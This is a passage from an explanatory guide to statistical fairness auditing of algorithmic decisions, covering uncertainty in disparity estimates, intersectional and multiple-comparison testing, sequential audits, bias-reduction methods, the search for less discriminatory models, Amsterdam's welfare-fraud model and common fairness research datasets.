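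Statistics can't determine what the tolerance should be, and whether a disparity exceeds it may depend on how the auditor expresses the tolerance. The 95% interval for the lender's impact ratio runs from about 0.70 to 0.80. This is very strong evidence of a gap, since the whole interval is well below 1, but much weaker evidence that the ratio is below four-fifths, since the interval extends to about that value.

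Tang and colleagues also propose a more sensitive test for early warnings. It misses fewer violations but produces more false alarms when the true gap is close to the tolerance. It suits an organisation deciding where to investigate, but a regulator considering a penalty should use the stricter version.

An organisation must still decide what to do after an inconclusive result. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, suggest correcting the system, collecting more data, continuing to monitor, or doing nothing for now, depending on the likely size of the gap, the uncertainty about it, the number of people in the affected group and the consequences of a mistake. In their simulations, choosing this way reduced the average loss from decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the size of the gap alone, although any such reduction depends on how serious each kind of mistake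 is. For the branch, the appropriate response is to collect more data, because the gap could be very large but the estimate rests on only 25 people from group B.

More data doesn't help if the auditor is wrong about what fair decisions would look like. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) reports tests on simulated cities where decisions were fair but varied from place to place for harmless reasons. A test that ignored this variation wrongly flagged 11.0% of cities at a sample size of 400, 16.4% at 800 and 21.4% at 1,600. A test with the correct baseline flagged about 5% at every size. Errors in inferring people's race don't shrink with sample size either, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for them.

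Checking whether an update has reduced a disparity is harder than detecting the disparity itself, because the change is often smaller. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) compares three ways of calculating the interval for such a change in 2,000 simulated audits. The methods that reached a conclusion more often were also wrong in a larger share of the cases they decided. One method reached a conclusion in 81 audits and was wrong in 3 of them (about 4%), while the other two reached conclusions in 419 and 572 audits and were wrong in 43 (about 10%) and 64 (about 11%).

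### Groups defined by several attributes

A system can pass separate tests for race and sex but still treat combinations of the two very unequally. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that approves only Black men and white women. The table shows the approval rates when the four groups are the same size.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
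|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White applicants | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compared only the totals by race and by gender would find no disparity, though the classifier refuses every Black woman and every white man. The example is extreme, but Kearns and colleagues found similar hidden gaps when they applied standard learning methods to real data.

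Testing every combination of attributes soon leaves too few people in each. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so the invented lender would have about two applicants in each. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a group must be for a test to be able to show that it is at a disadvantage. If a system refuses 30% of people overall, at least six people in a group of 10 must be refused for the result to be significant. If it refuses half, at least nine must be. If it refuses 90%, the group must have at least 35 members, even if all of them are refused.

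Ferrara and colleagues use an ordinary confidence interval when there are at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals both inside and outside the group. For smaller numbers, they use a Bayesian method that starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible, then updates using the counts. They compared their approach with a fixed limit of 10 percentage points on 20 random train-test splits of the COMPAS data. For one small group, the fixed limit indicated a violation in roughly half the splits, while their test gave the same result every time.

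Another approach is to give small groups less weight. Kearns and colleagues multiply a group's gap from the overall selection rate by the group's share of the population. At the invented lender, group B is 11.4 points below the overall rate and makes up 40% of applicants, which gives 4.6 points. A group 40 points below the overall rate that made up 2% of applicants would score only 0.8. This weighting keeps noisy results from dominating the audit, but it also makes severe treatment of a small minority look minor. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that as groups shrink, measures become either statistically meaningless or, if they lower the standard to make estimation possible, morally inadequate. An auditor should combine several months of decisions to enlarge the groups where possible. If groups are still too small, the report should list them as untested,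 not as having passed.

When there are too many combinations to check one by one, Kearns and colleagues use a learning algorithm to search for the group with the largest weighted gap. They prove that no fast method can find it in every case, but standard algorithms often work in practice. The auditor has to limit the search to groups with a simple definition, because otherwise any imperfect classifier would seem unfair to the group of everyone it misjudged.

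### Correcting for many comparisons

An auditor who tests enough groups will find a statistically significant gap even in a fair system. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. In the pymetrics study, testing each of the 772 positions at that level would have flagged about 39 of them even if none had a real gap, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

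The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups rather than the chance of having any. To apply it, the auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit of 5% × its rank ÷ the number of tests. The auditor then flags the group with the largest p-value that is within its limit, along with every group ranked before it.

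| Group | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.008 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.017 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.033 | No |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.042 | No |
| 6 | 0.600 | 0.050 | No |

Without a correction, the auditor in this invented example would flag four groups. Bonferroni's limit of 0.0083 would leave only two.

The choice between the two kinds of correction depends on what the audit is for. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, examined COMPAS scores for 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, sex and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above average, and allowed 10% of the flags to be false on average. To certify that a system performs adequately, they use a stricter standard that requires the bounds for all the groups to hold at once with 95% confidence.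 They consider wrongly declaring a system fair more harmful than wrongly flagging a group.

### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

An ordinary significance test produces too many false alarms if auditors stop as soon as the answer looks clear, which they may want to do when they pay for each query or monitor a system in use. An auditor who checks the results at ten evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant one, has a false-alarm rate of about 19% instead of 5%.

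Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this with a test that works like a series of bets. An auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and, before seeing each pair of decisions (one from each group), bets part of the money that group A will do better. If the stake is 40%, the money grows by 40% when the lender approves only the applicant from A, shrinks by 40% when it approves only the one from B, and otherwise stays the same. If the lender treats the groups alike, the auditor can't expect to make a profit, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every pair and report a disparity as soon as the total reaches £20. At the invented lender's approval rates, this would take roughly 75 to 80 pairs. A real auditor wouldn't know the best stake in advance, so the method adjusts it using earlier results.

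The 2026 study by Pitsiorlas and colleagues uses a rule that can also end in a finding of compliance. After each query, the auditor finds the best explanation of the data with a gap within the 5-point tolerance and the best one with a larger gap, then compares how well they fit. The auditor reports a violation if the larger gap fits at least 16 times better, and compliance if the smaller gap fits at least about 4.75 times better. Otherwise, the audit continues, up to a maximum of 4,000 queries. The researchers tested the rule 20 times on each of several income classifiers, comparing women with men. The table shows results for one type of model when the auditor saw only its decisions.

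| Data and measure | True gap | Average queries | Correct | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older US census data, selection rate | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| California survey data, selection rate | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| Older US census data, true positive rate | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |
| California survey data, true positive rate | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |

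Stopping early saves the most when the gap is far above the tolerance. When the gap is close to the tolerance, the audit usually ends without an answer. True positive rates are harder to test because only people with a positive true outcome count towards them. In the third row, a conventional test using all 3,362 such people was right every time, as expected, because the researchers used the same people to define the correct answer. They describe their stopping limits as working rules without guaranteed error rates. The betting method is a better choice for an auditor who needs a firm limit on false accusations.

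### Variation from the audit itself

Results can also change because an audit contains random steps, such as choosing which records train a model and which test it. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) compared the effect of this randomness with that of missing data on race and sex. The study used US census survey data to predict income, employment, public health coverage and whether someone had moved. Each of these four tasks had 28 splits, or ways of dividing the data by year or state into training and test sets. Tomar ran each split with five seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, giving 4 × 28 × 5 = 560 clusters.

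Each audit compared an ordinary model with four methods for reducing disparities and recommended one of the five. Tomar then hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the methods, in ten patterns, and applied four rules for choosing the best method. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of these 22,400 comparisons. It changed more often, in 53.8% of comparisons, when Tomar kept every label and reran the audit with another random seed, so the 37.3% figure alone doesn't show that missing labels make audits unreliable.

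Hiding every label produced the highest rate of change, 60.2%, but part of this was an artefact of how the program broke ties. Without labels, two of the methods gave the same predictions as the ordinary model, and the program chose among the three alphabetically. When Tomar counted identical models as one, the rate fell to 43.7%.

Tomar acknowledges a weakness in the rerun baseline. Changing the seed also changed which records the audit sampled, while hiding labels did not. A rerun on fixed records would probably change fewer recommendations, and some patterns of missing labels might then change more recommendations than a rerun does. The study also used the full labels to evaluate the methods, so it measures how missing labels affect the choice of method, not how well an auditor without those labels could measure a gap.

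Tomar also found that a method can improve the published fairness measure while making the system worse for everyone. Setting separate thresholds to bring groups closer to equalized odds narrowed the gap between race-and-sex groups by 8.7 points on average, but it also reduced accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and in the worst-off group. Part of that loss arose because this method optimized balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with positive and negative outcomes, while the others optimized ordinary accuracy. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points overall and 3.2 in the worst-off group. Tomar concludes that the method levelled down, narrowing the gap by making results worse instead of helping the groups that were behind.

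When the method lowered accuracy for the worst-off group, a different group was worst off afterwards in 73.4% of cases. But simply rerunning the ordinary model changed which group was worst off 58.4% of the time, so only the 15-point difference is evidence that the method had an effect.

The computer that runs a model can add further variation. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept the model, records and threshold fixed but varied the precision of the arithmetic. Small changes in precision altered some individual decisions but no audit verdicts in their main tests. Lower-precision versions, like those companies use to save computing costs, sometimes altered the verdict too. At lower precision, one language model selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and the gap between the sexes fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, within a 5-point limit. When Zhang and Chu compared the two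 versions at the same number of selections, the lower-precision version also exceeded the limit.

For a smaller language model and two kinds of conventional model, these versions changed 6 of the 17 verdicts where the confidence interval included the limit, and none of the other 43. An auditor should therefore report a result as undecided when the interval includes the limit, even if the estimate passes.

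### What an audit report should disclose

Tomar proposes nine disclosures, covering what the audit compared, how much the result varies by itself, and who is made worse off by a correction. The table combines them with requirements from the other studies.

| The report should state | Otherwise, a reader might |
|---|---|
| The model version, settings, numerical precision, threshold and date | Apply the verdict to a system nobody tested |
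| The main measure and tolerance, and when the auditor chose them | Miss that the auditor chose them to suit the result |
| Counts for each group, how the auditor learned who belonged to it, and how many people have no recorded group | Trust a rate from 25 people as much as one from 800 |
| Who is missing from the group data, and whether the loss is random | Assume that the remaining people are typical |
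| An interval for each gap, and the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect | Take "no significant gap" to mean "no gap" |
| Every group tested, the correction for multiple tests, and the groups left out as too small | Mistake a lucky finding, or an untested group, for evidence |
| The rule for stopping | Overlook repeated checks that raised the false-alarm rate |
| Every method considered, the rule for choosing one, and any that gave identical predictions | Mistake a change of name for a change in decisions |
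| The same results from a complete rerun | Attribute ordinary variation to missing data or a new method |
| Results for combinations of attributes, and which group is worst off, beside the overall accuracy | Miss a loss that a narrower gap conceals |

Most of this requires no new data, and the rerun takes only computing time. Tomar has not yet tested the nine disclosures with regulators or other readers of audits, so it isn't clear how well they prevent these mistakes.

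The list of omitted groups matters most when there are many combinations. Tomar left out any group with fewer than 25 people in the test data. Of 18 possible combinations of race and sex, an average of 5.8 fell below that limit, and 91.4% of the audits omitted at least one. New York City's rules for hiring audits instead allow auditors to leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data. For an employer with 100,000 applicants, the published audit could leave out a category of 1,900 people, even though that is enough people to estimate the category's selection rate to within about 2 percentage points.

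## Explaining a disparity and reducing it

When chance can't explain a gap, the auditor can test other explanations. Members of group B may more often have a characteristic that the lender has good reason to consider, the lender may be holding them to a higher standard, or a single input may account for most of the difference. The results affect which fix is likely to work.

### Comparing applicants in similar positions

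Suppose the auditor divides the invented lender's 2,000 applicants by the size of their debts relative to their income.

| | Approved, group A | Approved, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low debts | 765 of 900 (85%) | 304 of 400 (76%) | 9 points |
| High debts | 135 of 300 (45%) | 144 of 400 (36%) | 9 points |
| Everyone | 900 of 1,200 (75%) | 448 of 800 (56%) | 19 points |

Half of group B has high debts, compared with a quarter of group A. That difference accounts for 10 of the 19 points, and the other 9 remain among people with similar debts. *Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) calls this measure conditional demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates among people who share a legitimate characteristic. Its example compares men and women with the same level of education who apply for a job. When several factors matter, auditors usually estimate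 the remaining gap with a regression.

The result depends on which factors the auditor treats as legitimate. The earlier rule approves everyone in the north of the city and no one in the south, and so approves 90% of group A and 20% of group B. Within each district the gap is zero, so an auditor who adjusts for district will clear a lender that uses district as a proxy for race. Adjusting for debts can cause the same problem less obviously. If the lender has charged group B higher interest for years, some of B's high debts result from the lender's own conduct, and adjusting for them removes the effect of that discrimination from the measurement.

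Waller and colleagues point out that factors related to the decision are often correlated with protected attributes, as years of experience are with age. A factor is easier to defend if it predicts repayment within each group and the lender didn't influence it. The auditor should choose the factors before seeing the results and publish the unadjusted gap beside the adjusted one. The remaining 9 points don't prove discrimination either, because the groups may differ in something the files don't record.

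### The outcome test

An outcome test compares what happened to the people a system selected. The hypothetical lender would be using one if it argued in its defence that it can't be holding group B to a higher standard because B's borrowers default more often than A's.

The test can suggest bias against the wrong group when one group contains more very safe applicants. Suppose another lender approves members of group A who have at least a 70% chance of repaying but requires at least an 80% chance for group B.

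| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800, all approved | None |
| 85% | None | 400, all approved |
| 75% | 200, all approved | 200, all refused |

On average, 91% of A's borrowers repay and 85% of B's. By an outcome test, the lender would appear lenient towards B, although it refused 200 members of B who were exactly as safe as 200 members of A whom it approved. The 800 very safe applicants in group A raise A's average repayment rate and hide the lower standard applied to A.

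Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. The relevant comparison is between people who were only just approved in each group, who repay 75% of the time in A and 85% in B. With a classifier, an auditor can look at borrowers who scored just above the threshold, if there are enough of them, but when a human loan officer decides, nobody records a score, so the auditor can't easily tell who was only just approved.

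### What feature attributions can show

Feature-attribution tools divide a classifier's score among its inputs. Suppose group A scores 8 points higher than group B on average, and a tool attributes 3 points of the gap to debts, 2.5 to postcode, 2 to income and 0.5 to job history. This gives the auditor reason to examine postcode, but it doesn't show whether using postcode is justified or why the groups live in different places.

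The division can also be arbitrary. If two columns in the data both record the district, a model might put all its weight on one of them or half on each. The decisions would be the same either way, but the attributions would differ. For complex models, many tools explain a simplified copy, as Barach's did, so the attributions may not add up to the full disparity.

Attributions don't reveal a faulty label. For the hospital algorithm, an attribution tool would have listed past costs and diagnoses, which look like reasonable inputs for a medical program. Retraining the classifier without the suspect input is a more direct check, because it shows how much the gap and the accuracy change. If the gap stays the same, other inputs probably carry the same information.

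### Five repairs

Waller and colleagues group technical repairs by whether they alter the training data, the training process or the finished model's output. Changing the label comes before all of these.

| Repair | What changes | Main cost | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better label | The outcome the classifier predicts | Collecting the new outcome | Lowest, because the change has a purpose of its own |
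| More data | The number and range of examples | Time and money | Low, though recording ethnicity may need a legal basis |
| Reweighted data | How much each past case counts | Scores may stop matching real outcomes | Uncertain, because training uses the protected attribute |
| Constraint in training | What the algorithm tries to minimise | Some accuracy, and other gaps may widen | Uncertain, for the same reason |
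| Group-specific thresholds | The score each person needs | The organisation must know everyone's group | Highest, because people with equal scores get different decisions |

A better label addresses the cause when the classifier was trained to predict the wrong thing, as it was at the hospital. More data helps when a group has too few examples, but if prejudiced supervisors assigned the labels, training on more of their ratings will only make the classifier reproduce their prejudice more precisely.

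Reweighting makes some past cases count more than others in training. A common version chooses weights that remove the link between group and outcome. At the lender, 60% of the 2,000 applicants are in group A and 69% of all applicants would repay, so without a link group A would have 0.6 × 0.69 × 2,000 = 828 repayers. It has 900, so each gets a weight of 828 ÷ 900 = 0.92. Repayers in group B get a weight of 1.15, and defaulters get 1.24 in group A and 0.78 in group B. After weighting, both groups appear to repay 69% of the time. The recorded rates are 75% and 60%, so a model trained with these weights will tend to predict less repayment than recorded for group A and more for group B. This correction is reasonable if the recorded difference comes from biased labels, but it makes predictions less accurate if the difference is genuine.

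A constraint in training adds a penalty for the gap between groups. For example, the algorithm might minimise the error rate plus 0.1 times the gap. A model with 15% errors and an 18-point gap then scores 0.150 + 0.018 = 0.168, while one with 16% errors and a 5-point gap scores 0.160 + 0.005 = 0.165, so the algorithm selects the second. With a weight of 0.05, it would select the first. Whoever at the organisation chooses the weight is also deciding how much accuracy to give up.

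A lender can set a separate threshold for each group without retraining the model. It could lower B's threshold until it approved 432 of the 480 people who would repay, the same 90% as in group A. If applicants just below the current threshold repay 70% of the time, the lender would approve about 21 more defaulters along with the 48 more repayers. At £1 earned per repaid loan and £4 lost per default, it would lose about £36 on these additional loans. US employment law forbids different cut-offs by race or sex, and a lender that used them would be deciding by race.

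The legality of reweighting and training constraints is less settled, because the finished model can apply the same formula to everyone. They would still be risky under the Office of Legal Counsel's view of neutral steps meant to change the racial balance. Changing a label to measure medical need is easier to defend, because a hospital would have reason to do it even if the disparity stayed the same.

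### How the repairs compare

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight conventional methods for reducing disparities on three standard research datasets. The table gives some of the results for predicting high incomes from US census records, comparing women with men. Each figure is an average over four kinds of model and three runs.

| Repair | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates |
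|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 18.1 points | 9.6 points |
| Adjusting correlations in the training data | 84.5% | 13.3 points | 2.8 points |
| Removing the parts of inputs linked to sex | 84.4% | 13.3 points | 12.0 points |
| Penalising predictions that reveal sex | 84.1% | 4.8 points | 21.8 points |
| Changing outputs to equalise error rates | 82.6% | 10.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Changing borderline decisions | 77.6% | 3.6 points | 15.7 points |

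Penalising predictions that reveal sex cut the selection gap by almost three-quarters but more than doubled the gap in true positive rates. An organisation that reported only the first figure would seem to have nearly solved the problem. On the COMPAS data, the same repair widened the selection gap between the sexes, which it was meant to reduce, from 28.4 to 34.8 points. Equalising error rates nearly eliminated the racial gap in COMPAS selection rates, from 28.7 points to 2.4, but accuracy fell from 64.6% to 60.5%. Adjusting correlations in the training data left a gap of 8.0 points and barely reduced accuracy. These results don't support a general ranking of repairs, so an organisation has to compare several on its own data.

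Li and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace these methods. They turned each person's record into a sentence and gave the model 16 labelled examples. In most versions, they chose the examples to balance the groups or outcomes. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the average gaps were much larger than with the conventional repairs, which reduced them by 48% to 60%, depending on the measure. The conventional repairs were also 11% more accurate. Using GPT-5 and three other stronger models did not change the overall result on the census data.

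Earlier studies had reported better results for language models, and Li and colleagues traced much of the difference to those studies' test data, which had equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome. When Li and colleagues switched from such a test set to one with the natural mix, the selection gap more than doubled. Training a language model on all the records instead of 16 examples helped, but produced no significant improvement in fairness over conventional methods. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and may do better, but anyone proposing to use one should compare it with a conventional repair on realistic data.

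### The levelling-down objection

Making the better-off group's results worse can equalize the rates. The lender could bring group A's true positive rate down to B's 80% by refusing another 90 people in A who would repay. The gap would close without helping anyone in group B. Tomar found that separate thresholds reduced accuracy even in the worst-off group, which shows that this can happen in practice.

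One reply is that a fairness measure can be satisfied in more than one way. The lender could instead raise B's rate to 90%, or add a condition that no group's results may get worse. This answers the objection when the lender can afford the improvement. But developers often tell the software only to minimise a gap, and it may then do so in the easiest way, even if that makes a group's results worse.

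The objection also has less force when places are limited. A hospital programme that admits 3% of patients has to leave out healthier patients to admit sicker Black patients, which redistributes a benefit according to need. In other cases, the better-off group's higher rate includes mistakes worth correcting. If the lender reduced A's false positive rate from 30% to 20%, it would avoid giving 30 people loans they can't repay.

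A more contested reply is that the loss itself can be justified, at least for a time. A company barred from selling a face classifier until it works for darker-skinned women has a strong reason to improve it. Whether the temporary loss is worthwhile depends on whether the company improves the product or withdraws it. Withdrawing a medical test that already works well for most patients could lead to deaths. An auditor can at least make the choice visible by reporting each group's results before and after the repair, as well as the gap.

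### Why equally accurate models can differ

US law lets a plaintiff win at the third step of a disparate-impact case by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such an alternative almost certainly exists for most models, because many models can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes, a phenomenon called model multiplicity.

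The invented lender makes 340 mistakes, counting wrong approvals and wrong refusals, so its accuracy is 83%. Another model might approve 48 more people in group B who would repay and 48 fewer such people in group A. It would make the same number of mistakes, but the selection rates would be 71% for group A and 62% for group B, a gap of 9 points instead of 19. Some of those 48 people in group A might reasonably object. Liu and colleagues would not count this model as an alternative, because it makes more mistakes about group A than the original does.

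Developers can find alternatives by retraining the same kind of model with a different random seed or a different sample of the data. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on census and mortgage data in which the selection gap often varied by about 20 percentage points between retrained models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 points.

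Companies object that such a search could go on forever. Hays and colleagues propose stopping when the expected benefit of one more model is less than its cost. They put an upper limit on that benefit by multiplying the smallest gap found so far by an upper limit on the chance that the next model will have a smaller one. If the smallest gap is 10 points after 100 models, the next model can be expected to reduce it by at most 0.74 points, with 95% confidence. If it is still 10 points after 1,000 models, the limit is 0.1 points. In their experiments, the true benefit fell much faster, to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models. Training cost about $0.00004 per model, but each model used at most 3,000 records. A large lender's models would cost far more and might vary less.

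### The limits on what a search can find

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, examined the defences a company might raise. The first is that accuracy requires the disparity. They measure a model's usefulness as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ reflects how bad a wrong approval is. A model with no gap in selection rates can be at least as useful as the current one whenever the current one scores no more than

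1 − min(n_A ÷ n₊, λ × n_B ÷ n₋) × (difference in base rates)

Here n_A and n_B are the sizes of groups A and B, where A has the higher base rate, n₊ is the number of people who would repay, and n₋ is the number who would not. With λ set to 1, the limit for the lender is 1 − (1,200 ÷ 1,380) × 0.15 = 0.87. The lender's classifier scores 0.87 − 0.25 = 0.62, far below the limit.

A perfect classifier would approve the 900 people in group A and the 480 in group B who would repay, leaving a 15-point gap in approval rates. Refusing 180 of the 900 would close the gap. That rule would approve 1,200 people who would repay and nobody who would default, whereas the lender approves 1,194 who would repay and 154 who would default. The trade-off between accuracy and equal selection rates is unavoidable only for classifiers much better than the lender's. The proof doesn't show that the lender's data are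 good enough to find such a rule.

The second defence is that the search is too difficult. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it quickly in every case. They also prove that a company with full information about its applicants could quickly find a model as close to the least discriminatory one as it liked. If the law requires only a meaningful improvement, the difficulty of finding the best model is a weak defence.

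Laufer and colleagues' third result favours companies. Someone who already has the outcomes can always construct a rule that looks perfect. For example, a rule could approve exactly the past applicants who repaid and every applicant since. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and show no gap between groups on the new data, but a bank couldn't use it because it approves every new applicant. They therefore argue that a court should ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to do better on future applicants, and should be suspicious of a model much more complex than the original.

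They then tried a simple search in which they trained 100 models, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of records, and tested it on another. On the census data, the selection gap fell by 4.5 points for decision trees and by about 1 point for random forests, which also became slightly more useful. On a smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, they found no significant reduction. When they retrained the random forests on new samples of the census data, the chosen model was the least discriminatory of the 100 only 37% of the time. A company can therefore search honestly and still reject a model that would have been fairer, so finding such a model in its files is poor evidence of bad faith.

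### Estimating what a company could have achieved

A plaintiff rarely has the data or computing power to build a rival to a company's model. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose estimating whether a better model exists without training one of that size. They use a scaling law, a formula that predicts the performance of large models from that of small ones. The auditor needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and the approximate size of the company's model and training set, and then follows these steps:

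1. Train several small models, each with a different penalty for the gap in selection rates.
2. Plot each model's error against its gap, and draw the frontier, the lowest error found for each size of gap.
3. Fit the formula's seven constants to this frontier, if possible using models of more than one size.
4. Enter the size of the company's model and training data to predict the frontier for models on that scale.
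5. Compare the company's model with the predicted frontier. If its gap is 19 points and the frontier has the same error at 8, the company could probably have removed about 11 points.

The formula has seven constants, so fitting it takes at least seven small models, and more are better. Cen and colleagues tried 100 penalties three times each for every frontier in their tests. The formula matched the results for models of several sizes well but not perfectly. More than one set of constants fitted the same points, so two experts could predict different frontiers for the large model. All the tests used synthetic data. The formula also measures performance by cross-entropy, a penalty for confident wrong predictions, and a company may say its business depends on something else. For now, the estimate is probably more useful for persuading a judge to order access to the model, a use Cen and colleagues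 suggest, than for winning the case.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Independent evaluations of the systems that public bodies use are rare, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency. Amsterdam is an exception because it gave journalists its code, its documents and test results for each group.

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers were choosing which welfare applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that uncovered errors. The model scored each applicant on 15 facts, such as assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged anyone above 0.56. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode.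 They also chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect.

The training data were weaker. They came from 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), so they could repeat caseworkers' prejudices. Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the model, says the city admitted its labels were open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of people on benefits.

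The first model produced these results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second row as its main measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure also avoids the selective-labels problem, because it requires outcomes only for people the model flagged. By this measure, people without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The last row shows a disparity in the opposite direction, because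 a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake.

The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers' error rates also differed between groups, but the groups they wrongly flagged more often were women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. It gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality whose cases had been worth investigating and more weight to those whose cases had not, and it did the reverse for Western nationalities. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city did not try to correct other gaps. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, fared even worse by comparison after the reweighting.

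Some people doubted that a better model was the answer. In March 2022 the Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, told the city to drop the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that correcting for nationality would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, for example.

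The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in a live pilot in 2023. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, which describes the city's plans, gives April to July. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

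Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because the model had learned from data in which problem cases were far more common than in real life. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but a low one doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. Some of the reversal may be due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of everyone, a 22% difference would be about 3 percentage points, and z would be only about 1.7. The reweighting may also have overcorrected, or the new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones.

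Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing, but accepted that the city could not say definitely that the model wasn't discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed so much bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to deciding whom to investigate, though the city had measured bias in their decisions too and had not systematically tried to correct it.

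## Choosing a research dataset that contains protected attributes

Researchers who devise a new repair or fairness measure can rarely try it on real applicants, as Amsterdam could, so they test it on public datasets that record an outcome and each person's protected attributes. They train a classifier on the data, apply the repair, and compare the accuracy and the remaining gap between groups with those of earlier methods. Organisations may then choose a repair based on these comparisons, so an error in a popular dataset can affect people who aren't in it.

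### Why three datasets dominate

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) documents 226 datasets found in 558 articles from 2014 to mid-2021. More than 100 of the datasets appeared only once, while three were far more common than the rest.

| Dataset | People in it | Label | Protected attributes | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 respondents to a US census survey in March 1994 | Income above $50,000 | Age, sex and race | 118 |
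| COMPAS | 7,214 defendants scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 | New arrest within two years | Age, sex and race | 81 |
| German Credit | 1,000 borrowers from a bank in southern Germany, 1973 to 1975 | Kept to the loan contract | Age, foreign-worker status, and a joint code for sex and marital status | 35 |

All three datasets come from real records and have base rates that differ between groups, so they pose the kind of problem that methods for repairing discrimination are meant to solve. Influential early papers used them, and later researchers needed the same data to compare their methods with the earlier ones. Free software toolkits then included Adult as a standard example.

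Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, say that academic conferences reinforce researchers' habit of reusing the same datasets. Reviewers may reject a paper that omits the usual dataset, and researchers sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment reviewers want, so they choose any free dataset with demographic labels. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges that the COMPAS data are flawed but still reports results on them so that readers can compare its method with the one it improves on.

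### Adult and its income threshold

Adult's strengths are that trained interviewers collected the answers for the US Census Bureau and that people reported their own race and sex, although one of the race categories, "Asian Pacific Islander", is now outdated. Its main fault is the label, which records whether someone earns more than $50,000. No bank or employer makes decisions by predicting that, and the choice of the $50,000 threshold has a large effect on the results.

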